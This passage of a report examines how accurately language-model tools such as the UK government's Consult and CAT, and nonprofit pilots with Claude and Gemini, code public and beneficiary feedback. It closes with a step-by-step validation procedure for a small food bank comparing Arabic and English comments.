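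Consult rarely used "Other" for answers that fell outside the list of codes. It used the code 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. KoboToolbox found the same weakness in its humanitarian benchmark. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had labelled a real reason "No reason given".

Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or a way to mark negative comments. Others were points the reviewers thought important but could not find on the list. Looking back, the reviewers felt that Consult's original long list had included most of these points and that they should have changed its themes less. Human approval of the codebook therefore introduced some of the errors.

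Most of the corrections involved a few themes. On one question, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 answers, and theme B second, with 277. After the review, B was first with 329 and A had 250. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. Makinson and colleagues still call the overall rankings near-identical, because themes moved about one place or less on average, and the UK government announced "nearly identical results".

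### The water commission

Consult next sorted responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers. The score between the two groups was 0.74. The government did not state whether the reviewers had seen Consult's choices before making their own.

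The same announcement makes a less fair comparison. Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time, but Consult had two chances to match and the groups had only one. A third group that agreed with each of the others 55 percent of the time could match at least one of them up to 77 percent of the time without being any more accurate.

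The Independent Water Commission (2025) used Consult for only part of its analysis and had experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. Of its 50,114 responses, 1,605 came through its own online form and about 44,000 came from two campaign surveys. Where a campaign's questions matched its own, the commission merged the answers, so the theme counts for those questions may mostly reflect campaign supporters' views.

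### The disability benefits consultation

The largest evaluation of Consult is also the closest to beneficiary feedback, because many respondents used the services under discussion. In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) asked 17 open questions about reforms to disability benefits and employment support. One reform would have tightened the rules for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. The department received 47,983 responses. Of these, 14,763 answered its own questions, and most of the rest came from a campaign platform's surveys. Among people who gave the information, about 72 percent had a health condition or disability, or had received PIP.

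For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers in two phases. Two people reviewed each answer in the first phase, and one person did in the second. In both phases, reviewers started from Consult's themes. A smaller check followed after the consultation had closed.

| Phase | Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | 17,000 | One reviewer with another | 65% | 0.710 |
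| Single review | 70,738 | Consult with a reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Check after closing | 3,400 | Consult with a reviewer | 73% | 0.849 |

The Incubator concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process because it agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. DWP then used Consult for the whole consultation.

This comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its themes. Suppose each reviewer independently changes the themes on 27 percent of answers. Each then agrees with Consult on 73 percent of answers, but both leave the themes unchanged on only 53 percent (0.73 × 0.73), and they agree on few of the others because they rarely make the same change. Consult would therefore beat the human benchmark. The real reviewers agreed with each other on 65 percent of answers, so their changes overlapped, but not enough to remove Consult's advantage.

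Policy experts also revised the themes between the two phases, so the scores of 0.710 and 0.816 come from different answers and partly different codebooks. The large number of reviews makes the scores very precise, with a margin of about 0.003 for the second, but does not correct for these differences.

The scores varied much more on the campaign platform's surveys, which asked, for example, what losing PIP would mean for the respondent's life. In the double review, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single review, its score rose to 0.86. The Incubator considered the two results together encouraging, but the near doubling probably reflects a change in the themes or in how the reviewers worked. A charity with such results should find out what changed before using the higher figure.

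Reviewers added themes 19,047 times in the single review and removed them 6,498 times, so Consult had assigned about 12,500 fewer themes in total than the reviewers thought correct. The Incubator suggests that the reviewers included themes more readily than Consult did. Reviewers also chose "None of the above" for 4.5 percent of answers. Consult did not have this option, so it could only assign a listed theme or leave the answer without one.

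### Why people agree with an answer they have seen

People's judgements tend to stay close to a starting value, which psychologists call anchoring. In theme mapping, anchoring is likely to be strongest for ambiguous answers. A remark about "the stress of being reassessed" could belong under mental health, the assessment process, or both. People coding it on their own might choose any of these, but a reviewer who sees one already ticked will probably accept it as reasonable.

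Reviewing also takes less effort if the reviewer changes nothing. Missed themes are probably harder to notice than wrong ones, because a wrong theme is already ticked on the screen, while finding a missing one requires comparing the answer with the whole list. DWP's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer, which leaves little time to check a long list.

The reviewers changed more than a quarter of the answers in the single review, and far more in the first round on the campaign surveys, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. Seeing a suggestion can also make people more accurate by pointing out a theme they would have overlooked. A score from reviewers who saw the model's answer therefore combines genuine agreement, help from the model and deference to it.

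An evaluator could measure how the tool's themes influence reviewers by giving all reviewers the same consultation responses and randomly assigning each reviewer to see the themes or start from a blank list. Neither the Incubator nor the Department for Transport did this.

### Blind and non-blind results for the transport tool

The Department for Transport tested CAT in blind and non-blind conditions, but on different texts. In the blind test, CAT applied the human coders' themes to answers that people had coded without seeing its output. In the non-blind test, social researchers corrected CAT's codes on samples from live projects.

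| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Answers | 9,098 | 720 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The largest difference is in precision. People left out many of the themes that CAT assigned when they coded on their own, but accepted nearly all of them when they could see CAT's themes. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but CAT may also have found themes that people working alone missed.

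The blind and non-blind tests also used different texts and coders, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap. Most of the blind answers came from paid online workers responding to research questions, and other online workers helped to code them. The non-blind answers came from a consultation on driving test bookings and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. Within the blind test, F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions.

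The department also compared CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other on ten questions. On the eight coded with online workers, CAT's kappa was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the human coders'. On one question that two trained researchers coded blind, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers but only 0.60 between CAT and the researchers. On the Kharkiv question, where the researchers were correcting CAT's codes, kappa was 0.92 for CAT and 0.75 for people. The human figures for these last two questions are each based on only 50 answers, but the pattern suggests that how CAT compares with people depends on who the coders are and whether they have seen its codes.

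Finding the themes was harder than applying them. In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or 75 percent. In live projects it found 90 percent of the themes on the final list, but officials had started from CAT's list when they wrote the final one. No later step can count a theme missing from the approved list. The department cites an earlier experiment, by several of CAT's developers, in which people and models each used their own themes and the best model reached an F1 of only 0.45.

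For this reason, the department asks staff to spend their time reviewing the list of themes, and makes checking the mapping optional. That is a sensible priority, but without a check, officials won't know whether CAT does well or badly on their own question. CAT reports a confidence interval for each theme's share, but the interval covers only the uncertainty due to who responded, not CAT's coding errors.

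### Whether accuracy differed between groups

The Incubator compared answers from people who said they had a disability or health condition with answers from people who said they did not. Reviewers changed Consult's themes in 27.0 percent of the first group's answers and 27.6 percent of the second's. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815 respectively, and reviewers used "None of the above" for 4.4 percent of answers in both groups.

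These figures are good evidence against a large difference in overall accuracy between the groups, subject to the effects of anchoring, but they don't rule out false gaps on particular themes. If Consult missed requests for help with transport from disabled people and requests for training from everyone else, its average accuracy could be the same for both groups while the comparison between them was wrong on both themes. The Incubator could check this with its existing data by comparing Consult's count for each theme with the reviewers' count, separately for each group.

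The disabled group also combined people with depression, blindness, chronic pain and learning disabilities, who may write very differently. The consultation form did not ask about sex, age, ethnicity or first language, so the Incubator could not test those characteristics.

The Department for Transport tested more characteristics on a smaller sample of about 1,200 paid online workers, who answered three questions and gave their age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. The researchers used a regression to test whether these characteristics predicted each answer's F1 score, with blind human codes as the reference. Together, the characteristics explained almost none of the variation in scores. Answers from Asian respondents and people of mixed ethnicity scored about 0.03 higher than those from white respondents. Answers from people whose main language was not English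 scored 0.01 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The department acknowledges that online workers probably have better English and computer skills than the public. Only 11 respondents were 70 or over and 7 had no formal qualifications, so the test could not cover those groups. It also didn't examine whether CAT was more likely to miss themes raised by some groups than by others. Like the Incubator, the researchers averaged accuracy over all themes.

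Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the department had found CAT systematically less accurate for some groups, but the researchers had tested for this and found no evidence of it.

### Whether stable rankings are enough

Both teams argue that the order of the themes matters more than the exact counts. The Incubator would worry if the top theme fell to third place, but not if its count changed from 300 to 280. The Department for Transport adds that people choose whether to respond, so even a perfect count would not show what share of the public holds a view. It advises officials to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt".

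By this standard, Consult did well on the disability benefits consultation. Across 140 themes, the reviewers' corrections moved a theme by an average of half a place in the ranking, and only four themes moved three places. CAT's rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the human rankings in the blind test. The correlation was only 0.51 on one question, because most themes had nearly equal counts, so small errors reordered them.

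This is good enough for learning the main objections to a proposal, but the pooled ranking can stay the same even if the tool misses a group's main concern. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about support conversations, and 60 of them are deaf. Half of the deaf respondents and ten other people ask for sign language interpreters, so the theme appears in 4 percent of answers. The Incubator's ranking test left out themes below 5 percent. If the tool missed all 40 requests, the ranking in that test would not change, and the average F1 would fall by at most 0.04.

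Rankings also depend on how officials divide the themes. The Department for Work and Pensions asked how to design conversations with claimants who currently have little contact with it. In its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025), the top theme is accessible communication, with 1,438 answers. Three lower-ranked themes, "Avoid Punitive Measures" (741), "Harmful Mandatory Conversations" (741) and "Voluntary Initial Contact" (678), are all objections to pressure or compulsion. If few people raised more than one of them, a single theme for these objections would have come first. The accuracy test could not detect this effect because the tool and the reviewers used the same list of themes.

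For each question, DWP published the ten most common themes among all respondents together. It grouped less common themes and answers that made no relevant point under "Other". For the question on how to deliver Access to Work, a scheme that pays for support in the workplace, "Other" applied to 63.8 percent of answers. Readers cannot tell how many of these made a relevant point, or who made them. Consult's dashboard lets officials filter answers by respondents' characteristics, so DWP could have published a separate ranking for disabled people.

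### Criticism and decisions

Disability organisations criticised the consultation's questions before anyone had evaluated the coding. Disability Rights UK (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the consultation was a "sham" because the government was not asking about most of the changes that mattered to claimants. DPO Forum England's *Human Rights Failures Green Paper ‘Pathways to Work’ Consultation* (2025), a letter to the minister from a network of disabled people's organisations, also objected to the consultation. No disability organisation or parliamentary committee appears to have publicly examined Consult's coding since.

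Better coding could not have made up for the questions the consultation left out, but many people answered those questions anyway. DWP asked what support it should offer people who would lose PIP, and in 5,917 answers people said it should keep the existing rules. The department reports this as 52 percent, or "over half", but 5,917 is 47 percent of the 12,526 answers it lists for that question. It may have left some answers out of the total, but it does not explain the difference.

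The government dropped the PIP change while the consultation was still open, so the final theme counts cannot have prompted that decision. In October 2025 it was still considering the other proposals, along with evidence from public events and committees that include disabled people. The published record therefore contains no example of a benefits decision that depended on Consult's counts.

The counts still matter to people outside government. *Government's response to Pathways to Work consultation*, a blog post by the disability charity Together Trust, compares the published findings with the charity's own views. An organisation making this comparison has to rely on the department's list of themes because it cannot see the individual answers.

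*DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Department for Transport rolled out CAT in April 2026. According to the undated government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, Consult was still in testing and could not take on new consultations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2025 that officials were still working with lawyers on how to use AI while making sure that every response is properly read and considered.

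## Reports from nonprofits and service researchers

The Department for Work and Pensions had 125 people to review Consult's work. Few charities or aid agencies could assign that many, and their publications on coding feedback with language models are mostly short accounts of pilots.

### Adoption, rules and capacity

Most of these organisations now use AI for something. Of the 807 UK charities in the 2026 Charity Digital Skills Report, 79 percent use it routinely, according to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026). The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) surveyed 1,729 aid workers from more than 120 countries and found that 95 percent had used it for work. The aid workers chose to answer a survey about AI, so the share among all aid workers is probably lower.

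Neither survey has a published figure for the use of AI to code feedback. The closest figure is in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down* (Amar, 2026), an interim report on the UK survey. Among the first 240 or so charities to respond, 39 percent used AI for monitoring and evaluation, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Monitoring and evaluation includes tasks such as drafting reports, so the share using AI to code feedback is probably smaller. The early respondents may also have been keener on AI, since 88 percent of them used it, compared with 79 percent in the final results.

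Estimates of how many organisations have a written AI policy vary widely. Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness* reports that 7 percent of nonprofits had one in 2025, while 23 percent of the aid workers surveyed in 2026 said their organisation had one. The accountancy body ICAEW (2026) reports from the UK survey that 51 percent of charities lack one. Smaller organisations are less likely to have a policy. Thirteen percent of respondents from local aid organisations reported one, compared with 39 percent from UN agencies, although local organisations had the highest daily use of AI. A policy may cover only privacy, and none of these figures measures how many organisations compare a model's codes with human ones.

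Checking takes staff time and money, which are scarce. Only 34 percent of the aid workers had received AI training from their organisation. In the UK, 44 percent of charities were doing nothing to manage AI risks. BHP's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) found that 63 percent named squeezed finances as a barrier to digital progress, and that the share receiving digital funding from grant makers fell from 30 to 17 percent in a year. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026), based on 917 survey responses from nonprofits around the world, lists three barriers to adoption. The most common was a lack of staff time to learn (34 percent), followed by missing policies or strategy (29 percent) and cost (27 percent).

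### Themes that staff had to rewrite

Child Trends, an American research organisation, interviewed 17 women with low incomes in spring 2025 about their reproductive health care, to find ways to improve federally funded family planning clinics. Child Trends' *A Case Study on Using AI to Analyze Qualitative Interview Transcripts* (2025) describes how the team removed names and places, split the transcripts into single answers and gave them one at a time to a Google Gemini model. For each answer, the model either chose a theme from its existing list or added a new one with a three-word name.

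The resulting list was not good enough to use. "Positive staff interaction" was so broad that it could cover nearly any good experience with staff, while "empathetic, validating care" and "proactive, empathetic care" overlapped. Staff merged some themes, split others and wrote clearer definitions. They dropped "positive community support" because few women had mentioned it and it was not central to their experience. The model then recoded every answer with the revised list.

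The procedure may have caused some of these faults. A three-word name leaves little room to be specific, and a list that grows one answer at a time can depend on which answers come first. The Department for Transport's tool reduces that risk by shuffling the answers. However, the team saw fewer invented details when it gave the model single answers than when it gave it whole transcripts.

Staff reviewed a subset of the final codes, but Child Trends did not publish the size of the subset or the number of errors. There were 17 interviews, so staff could probably have checked every code.

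Beneficiaries can help staff revise a codebook. Ngumi (2024) reports that YouthTruth, which collects student feedback, had students help write the codebook it used to sort their answers.

### Interviews about diabetes care

Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's models for two tasks in a study of diabetes care at 12 American community health centres, reported in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*. The 167 interviews were with clinicians, managers, patient representatives and others, so most of the material was not feedback from patients.

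One task was to prepare feedback reports for the centres. Researchers first summarised each centre's work on 22 topics, and a model grouped the points into themes. The two researchers who tested this saved 30 and 55 percent of their time. A model also drafted comparisons between centres, but these were too general to act on. For example, the draft on remote appointments described how use varied with people's preferences and access to technology. The researcher's version also described how one centre had medical assistants run a clinic for the tests that patients must have in person. The reports sent to the centres used the researchers' own comparisons.

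The other job was coding the interviews, about 1.3 million words, to improve a programme that the team will introduce at eight more centres. The team broke its 19 codes into 177 narrower questions. For each question, software found passages with a similar meaning, and the model summarised them in short points, each with a quotation. A script then confirmed that the quotations were in the transcripts.

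The team noticed two biases while developing the method. When a question included examples, the model kept finding those and overlooked others. It also emphasised what the centres did well and underreported their problems, which would be a serious fault in a complaint system. The researchers therefore asked each question with and without examples, and added a version about barriers.

When nobody at a centre had discussed a topic, the software still retrieved loosely related passages, and the model treated them as relevant. The model also presented one person's remark as if it described the whole centre. Because of these errors, the researchers often went back to the transcripts before drawing a conclusion.

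The team checked the method against manual coding of six interviews on four codes, which covered 24 of the 3,173 combinations of interview and code, or less than 1 percent. They judged the differences similar to those between two human researchers and did not calculate an error rate. They argue that agreement between coders is a poor measure of quality in interpretive work, an objection similar to Braun and Clarke's.

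Checking more would have been slow. One researcher needed 20 hours to code three interviews for four codes, and at that pace the whole set would have taken nearly two years. The team had nine months between collecting the data and introducing the revised programme, so without a model they would have had to leave out most of the material.

The researchers added support for staff wellbeing to the programme after the coded interviews showed that all the centres struggled to keep staff. The results also led them to put less emphasis on assigning each patient to a particular clinician and more on maintaining trust. They had already suspected both problems, so the coding mainly confirmed their beliefs. A model that readily finds support for whatever it is asked about is a weak test of such beliefs, though going back to the transcripts reduces the risk of false confirmation.

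### Comparisons with an organisation's own analysis

Candid, which publishes data on nonprofits and foundations, had its researchers and Claude analyse the same 24 interviews with nonprofit leaders. Their counts of how many interviews raised each theme never differed by more than one (Wormington, 2026, *Can nonprofits leverage AI to understand community feedback?*). Nonprofit leaders may express themselves more like the texts that models learn from than many programme users do.

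Similar counts can hide disagreements about individual interviews, and Candid did not publish how often its researchers and Claude agreed on those. The researchers also noticed things that Claude missed, including euphemisms and differences in how leaders from different racial backgrounds experienced gender. An organisation comparing groups would need to know about such differences.

Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve public services, tested models on client feedback that it had already analysed. Its *How to Start Small with AI Research Experiments* explains that staff compared the model's counts with their earlier tags, and its summaries with their own. In Connecticut, where thousands of people had replied to text messages about renewing food assistance, the model listed common problems and reasons for seeking help similar to those staff had identified, but staff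 found its insights fairly superficial.

This is a good way to test a model with little extra work. Staff had tagged the old projects without seeing the model's output, so it could not have influenced their tags in the way Consult's ticked themes may have influenced reviewers. But staff then revised their prompts until the model's results were as close as possible to their own tags, so the match would probably be worse on new comments. Code for America published no agreement figures.

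### Grading complaints by severity

Mercy Corps, an aid agency with more than 200 programmes, is testing Claude on complaints and other messages from the communities where it works. Claude translates each message, tags its theme and proposes one of six severity grades. A trained staff member then confirms or changes the grade, which determines who receives the message. If it is unclear whether an allegation of staff misconduct belongs in one of the two most serious grades, Mercy Corps tells staff to use the higher grade.

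Anthropic's *Mercy Corps accelerates global humanitarian response to community feedback with Claude* (2026) reports that a staff member ran 20 real cases through Claude, which agreed with the original human grades about 75 percent of the time. With only 20 cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. The figure also doesn't separate grades that were too severe, which waste some staff time, from grades that were too lenient, which could leave a person in danger if an allegation of abuse is treated as routine.

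Claude sometimes gave a different grade when staff ran the same case again. Clearer definitions made the grades more consistent, though Anthropic gives no figures. Some disagreements led staff to reconsider the original human grade, which helped them find weaknesses in their own grading.

Mercy Corps removes direct identifiers and the most sensitive content before Claude receives a message. This protects the sender but could remove the detail that shows how serious the message is. The staff member who confirms the grade sees the original and can correct for this, unless the proposed grade sways them.

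The International Rescue Committee has tested language models on the similar task of spotting messages about immediate risks such as self-harm or gender-based violence. The best models were about 99 percent accurate, but the test used invented messages because the agency had no labelled real ones. The agency's highest priority was to repeat the test with real messages, which could include dialects missing from the machine-translated Arabic and French versions.

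### Limits of pilot reports

Pilots are good at revealing faults visible in the output, such as overlapping themes or a grade that changes between runs, but much worse at revealing missed comments. Most of these organisations did no systematic blind coding, so they cannot report error rates overall or for particular groups.

The reports may also be too favourable. The people who chose the tool wrote most of them, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, published the account of Mercy Corps' test. An organisation that tries a model and gives up has less reason to publish.

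Nelson, Glucroft and Pucilowski (2026), in *From Pilot to Practice*, are unusually open about failures in their pilots, which involved Social Impact, an evaluation firm, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency. ChatGPT was unreliable at finding identifying details in transcripts and sometimes marked whole paragraphs, so staff went back to finding them by hand. Coding quality varied with the model, prompt, codebook and background information, and no configuration suited every purpose. Machine translation saved more than $30,000 on an evaluation in Niger, but the transcription and translation tools sometimes altered what people had said so that the conversation made sense, and a coder working from the altered text would not know about the changes.

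### The missing link to decisions

As of December 2026, no published case appears to show miscoded feedback changing a grant, a service or a person's treatment. The health-centre study describes a decision based partly on coded interviews, but the team checked too few codes to know whether errors affected the decision.

The closest documented case involves grant descriptions, not beneficiary feedback. In April 2025 officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting project, cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. According to the Authors Guild, which challenged the cancellations in court, an official had entered thousands of grant descriptions into ChatGPT with the same prompt, which did not define "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

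ChatGPT labelled a grant for a museum's heating and air-conditioning system as DEI because better preservation would support "greater access to diverse audiences", Fortune (2026) reports. The government later cancelled the grant, and the museum recovered about 70 percent of the money. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled the grant cancellations unconstitutional, PBS reported. The judge also criticised the use of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

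The museum's label became public only because the grant holders knew they had lost something and went to court. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which also sued, notes that the court released the spreadsheets of labels in March 2026. People whose feedback a model has miscoded would rarely know they had anything to challenge.

Errors in one person's record are easier to notice. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the British charity CARE, describes research on transcription tools in social care and reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. These were recording errors, not coding errors, and a social worker who had been at the meeting could recognise them.

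Suppose a woman reports harassment and a model files her message under general comments. She never sees the code, gets no reply, and may conclude that the organisation ignored her. Staff see only one more general comment in the total.

Errors in totals are even harder to trace. Suppose 15 percent of a district's comments ask for a water point, but the model puts the share at 8 percent and the charity builds a clinic instead. Nobody looking at the clinic can tell that water should have come first. If residents complain about the lack of water, staff can easily blame the budget or the site. Even Earle-Richardson and colleagues, who had records of each step of the Ebola feedback, could not tell what the response's leaders would have done without the feedback.

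Few organisations are likely to be looking for such harm. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* reports that systematic tracking of AI's results was "very rare" among nonprofits in a software company's survey. In CDAC Network's *Community-in-the-loop*, Helen McElhinney warns that AI systems can outpace people's ability to question decisions or seek a remedy.

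Cases may also be lacking because feedback often has little influence on decisions, however well it is coded. Bain's *Why Customer Feedback Tools Are Vital for Nonprofits* (2019) cites a survey of 1,986 people in the social sector, 88 percent of whom made gathering feedback a priority. Only 13 percent used it as a top source of ideas for improving services, and two-thirds blamed a lack of staff and resources for not having feedback systems. Language models reduce the work of reading comments, so feedback, along with any coding errors, could start to affect more decisions. Mercy Corps, Save the Children and the aid agency CARE (unrelated to the British charity) already plan to use Claude to analyse community feedback in a joint project, according to Anthropic's *Mercy Corps on what AI makes possible in humanitarian work* (2026).

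## A checking procedure for organisations with little money

Two people can measure a model's errors in about three days' work each, if they choose comments at random and code them before seeing the model's answers. The example is an invented food bank with two staff and 1,200 comments from the past year, 1,000 in English and 200 in Arabic. One staff member reads Arabic, as does a volunteer who has signed the same confidentiality agreement as the staff.

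### Step 1: name the decision and the error that would change it

The food bank can afford one improvement, either delivering parcels on the estate where most of its Arabic-speaking families live or opening in the evenings for everyone. The board agrees to choose delivery if Arabic speakers mention trouble collecting parcels at least 10 percentage points more often than English speakers.

Writing this rule down before anyone has seen a count stops the board from changing the threshold later. Staff also know from the rule to check whether the model misses more of one group's complaints than the other's. They need to measure the model's accuracy on only one code, because errors on other codes, such as opinions about the tinned food, cannot affect this decision.

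### Step 2: ask whether a model is needed

*Navigating AI & Digitalization in M&E* (Glandon, 2026), a working draft from the Global Evaluation Initiative, advises evaluators to start from what they need to know rather than from a tool. For large volumes of stakeholder feedback, it lists having people code a stratified sample as an alternative to automated clustering.

If the food bank only wanted to know how common a complaint was, staff could code a random 300 comments by hand, with a margin of error of at most 5 points either side. Comparing Arabic and English comments takes a different sample, because a random 300 would include only about 50 Arabic comments and leave a margin of about 12 points on the gap. If staff instead code all 200 Arabic comments and a random 200 English ones, that margin falls to about 5 points. Coding these 400 comments at two minutes each would take about 13 hours.

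Many organisations of this size should stop here. The food bank continues because it is about to open a messaging line. It expects the line to bring 5,000 comments a year and wants each one sorted by topic so that someone can answer it.

### Step 3: write the codebook and test it on 50 comments

Staff draft a definition, an exclusion and a few examples for each code. Two people then separately code 50 comments from the previous year, 25 in each language. The later accuracy check must not include any comment that shaped the rules, so old comments are convenient here.

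Both coders apply "trouble collecting the parcel" to 10 comments, and they disagree on 6 others. Alpha is 0.69, in the tentative range. In a set this small, each disagreement moves alpha by about 0.05, so the reasons for the disagreements are more useful than the figure. Four of the six comments come from people who get their parcel only because a neighbour or relative collects it, a case the codebook does not cover. The coders decide that this counts as trouble collecting, and add a rule and an example to the codebook.

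Fifty comments are enough to expose common problems. If a gap in the rules affects 5 percent of comments, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the 50 will reveal it. If it affects 2 percent, the chance is 64 percent.

Coders should also be able to mark a comment as unclear. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as "no" can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid.

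### Step 4: fix the model, version and prompt

Staff test two or three models on the same 50 comments, using the revised codebook. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this kind of pilot over a fixed list of good models because models change so quickly. They also advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

Staff can also use the agreement target, which Fang and colleagues recommend setting in advance, to decide when to stop rewriting the prompt. The food bank will accept a model that differs from the agreed human codes on no more than 6 of the 50 comments, the number on which its own coders initially disagreed. Because staff adjusted the prompt using these same comments, the test can rule a model out but can't establish its accuracy.

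Staff then run all 1,200 comments through the model in one go, because a commercial provider could change the model between batches. They save the model's name and version, its reasoning setting, the date, the full prompt, the codebook and every label in one folder.

### Names, and where the model runs

Before sending comments to a commercial service, staff remove names, phone numbers and addresses. Code for America used Amazon Comprehend to do this automatically, but staff can do it by hand for 1,200 comments. A comment without names can still identify the speaker. If someone mentions being the only family on the estate with triplets, staff change this to "a large family", provided the detail doesn't affect the code.

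The alternative is to run an open-weights model on the organisation's own computer. Marston and colleagues' results for KoboToolbox's benchmark give an idea of how much accuracy this loses. The last column applies each model's error rate to 1,200 comments.

| Model | Where it runs | Main need named correctly | Errors in 1,200 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | Google's servers | 92.6% | 89 |
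| Gemma 4 26B, with reasoning | Own computer | 89.3% | 128 |
| GPT-oss-120b, with reasoning | Own server | 88.3% | 140 |
| GPT-oss-20b, with reasoning | Own computer | 83.2% | 202 |
| Gemma 4 26B, without reasoning | Own computer | 70.0% | 360 |

Using one of the better open models does little harm to totals, because staff will correct them anyway and a few more errors only widen the margin of error slightly. The errors matter more if the food bank uses the codes to decide who answers each comment. A model with a good average score can also be weak on a particular theme, as GPT-oss-120b is on discrimination. The benchmark used English text, so its results can't be used to predict how any of these models will do in Arabic.

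Some material should not go to a model. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group says in *Quality first* that it may rule out using models for interviews with vulnerable people, for example. Camuffo and colleagues would also avoid models for culturally sensitive judgements, and wherever the harm from errors would outweigh the time saved. Most comments about food parcels are less sensitive than life histories, but some will mention violence, debt or illness. The food bank's staff take those comments out of the file and code them by hand.

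### Step 5: blind-code a random sample

Staff randomly draw 200 of the 1,000 English comments and 100 of the 200 Arabic ones. Each coded English comment therefore represents 5 comments, and each Arabic one represents 2.

Staff also include all 24 comments that the model flagged under a rare code, reports that a volunteer asked for money. About 20 of these are not already in the sample. Each flagged comment is certain to be selected, so it represents only itself. Reserve Bank of Australia (2025) tested this kind of extra sampling in 1,000 simulated samples of 600 texts, in which the category of interest was rare. Both simple random and stratified samples gave the right sensitivity on average, but stratifying cut the variance of the estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

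Staff shuffle all the comments together on a sheet without the model's labels, so that the coder cannot tell which ones the model flagged.

### Step 6: report errors by group

Staff compare the two sets of codes and get these results for "trouble collecting the parcel":

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the sample | 200 | 100 |
| Both the coder and the model apply the code | 32 | 20 |
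| Only the coder applies it | 8 | 14 |
| Only the model applies it | 4 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 59% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 97% |

The sensitivity for Arabic is based on only 34 complaints, so the true figure could be from about 42 to 74 percent. Staff should give the number of complaints alongside each percentage.

The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) and the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development advise in *Balancing innovation and rigor*, their joint guidance note on testing language models, that the acceptable error depends on the task. A sensitivity of 75 percent and a precision of 60 percent may be enough for a first search of the literature, but judging whether a portfolio of projects has met its targets requires more. The food bank's model has a sensitivity of 75 percent and a precision of 89 percent across both languages, so it would meet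 the standard for a literature search even though it misses two in five Arabic complaints.

An organisation that does not record who is speaking cannot calculate error rates by group, but it can still run the matched-pair test.

Staff also read the 14 Arabic complaints that the model missed. Most describe depending on a neighbour, without using any word for difficulty or distance. Adding this pattern to the prompt now would mean coding a new validation sample, so the food bank waits until next year to do it.

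### Step 7: correct the figures and give a range

The model applied the code to 18 percent of all English comments and 22 percent of all Arabic ones, a gap of 4 points. Based on that gap, the board would have chosen to open in the evenings. The difference estimator adds 2 points to the English figure and 12 to the Arabic one.

| | Model's figure | Corrected figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 20% | 17 to 23% |
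| Arabic | 22% | 34% | 29 to 39% |
| Gap | 4 points | 14 points | 8 to 20 points |

The range for the gap includes the board's 10-point threshold, so the gap probably justifies delivery, but this is not certain. Staff can settle the question by coding the other 100 Arabic comments, which takes just over three hours. If they find 33 more complaints, the total is 67 in 200, or 33.5 percent. This figure has no sampling error because staff have read every Arabic comment. The gap is then 13.5 points, with a range of 10.5 to 16.5, so the board chooses delivery.

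Staff should do these sums in a spreadsheet. *The Evaluators guide to generative AI* (2026), by the evaluation firm Itad, reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave inconsistent totals and that Itad's team used spreadsheet formulas and human checks instead.

The range does not allow for families who never commented or for mistakes by the human coders.

### Step 8: repeat when something changes

How much of the check staff have to repeat depends on what has changed. If the food bank switches to a new model, it can run that model on the comments staff have already coded by hand. This takes an hour or two because the human codes are still valid. If the comments change, for example because the messaging line starts reaching younger people or receiving messages in a third language, staff need to code a new sample blind. Coding 300 of next year's 5,000 comments would take another 10 hours.

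Staff can also run the 50 pilot comments through the model every month. If many more labels change from one month to the next than between two runs on the same day, the provider has probably altered the model. A self-hosted model changes only when someone replaces it.

### Disclosures of abuse or danger

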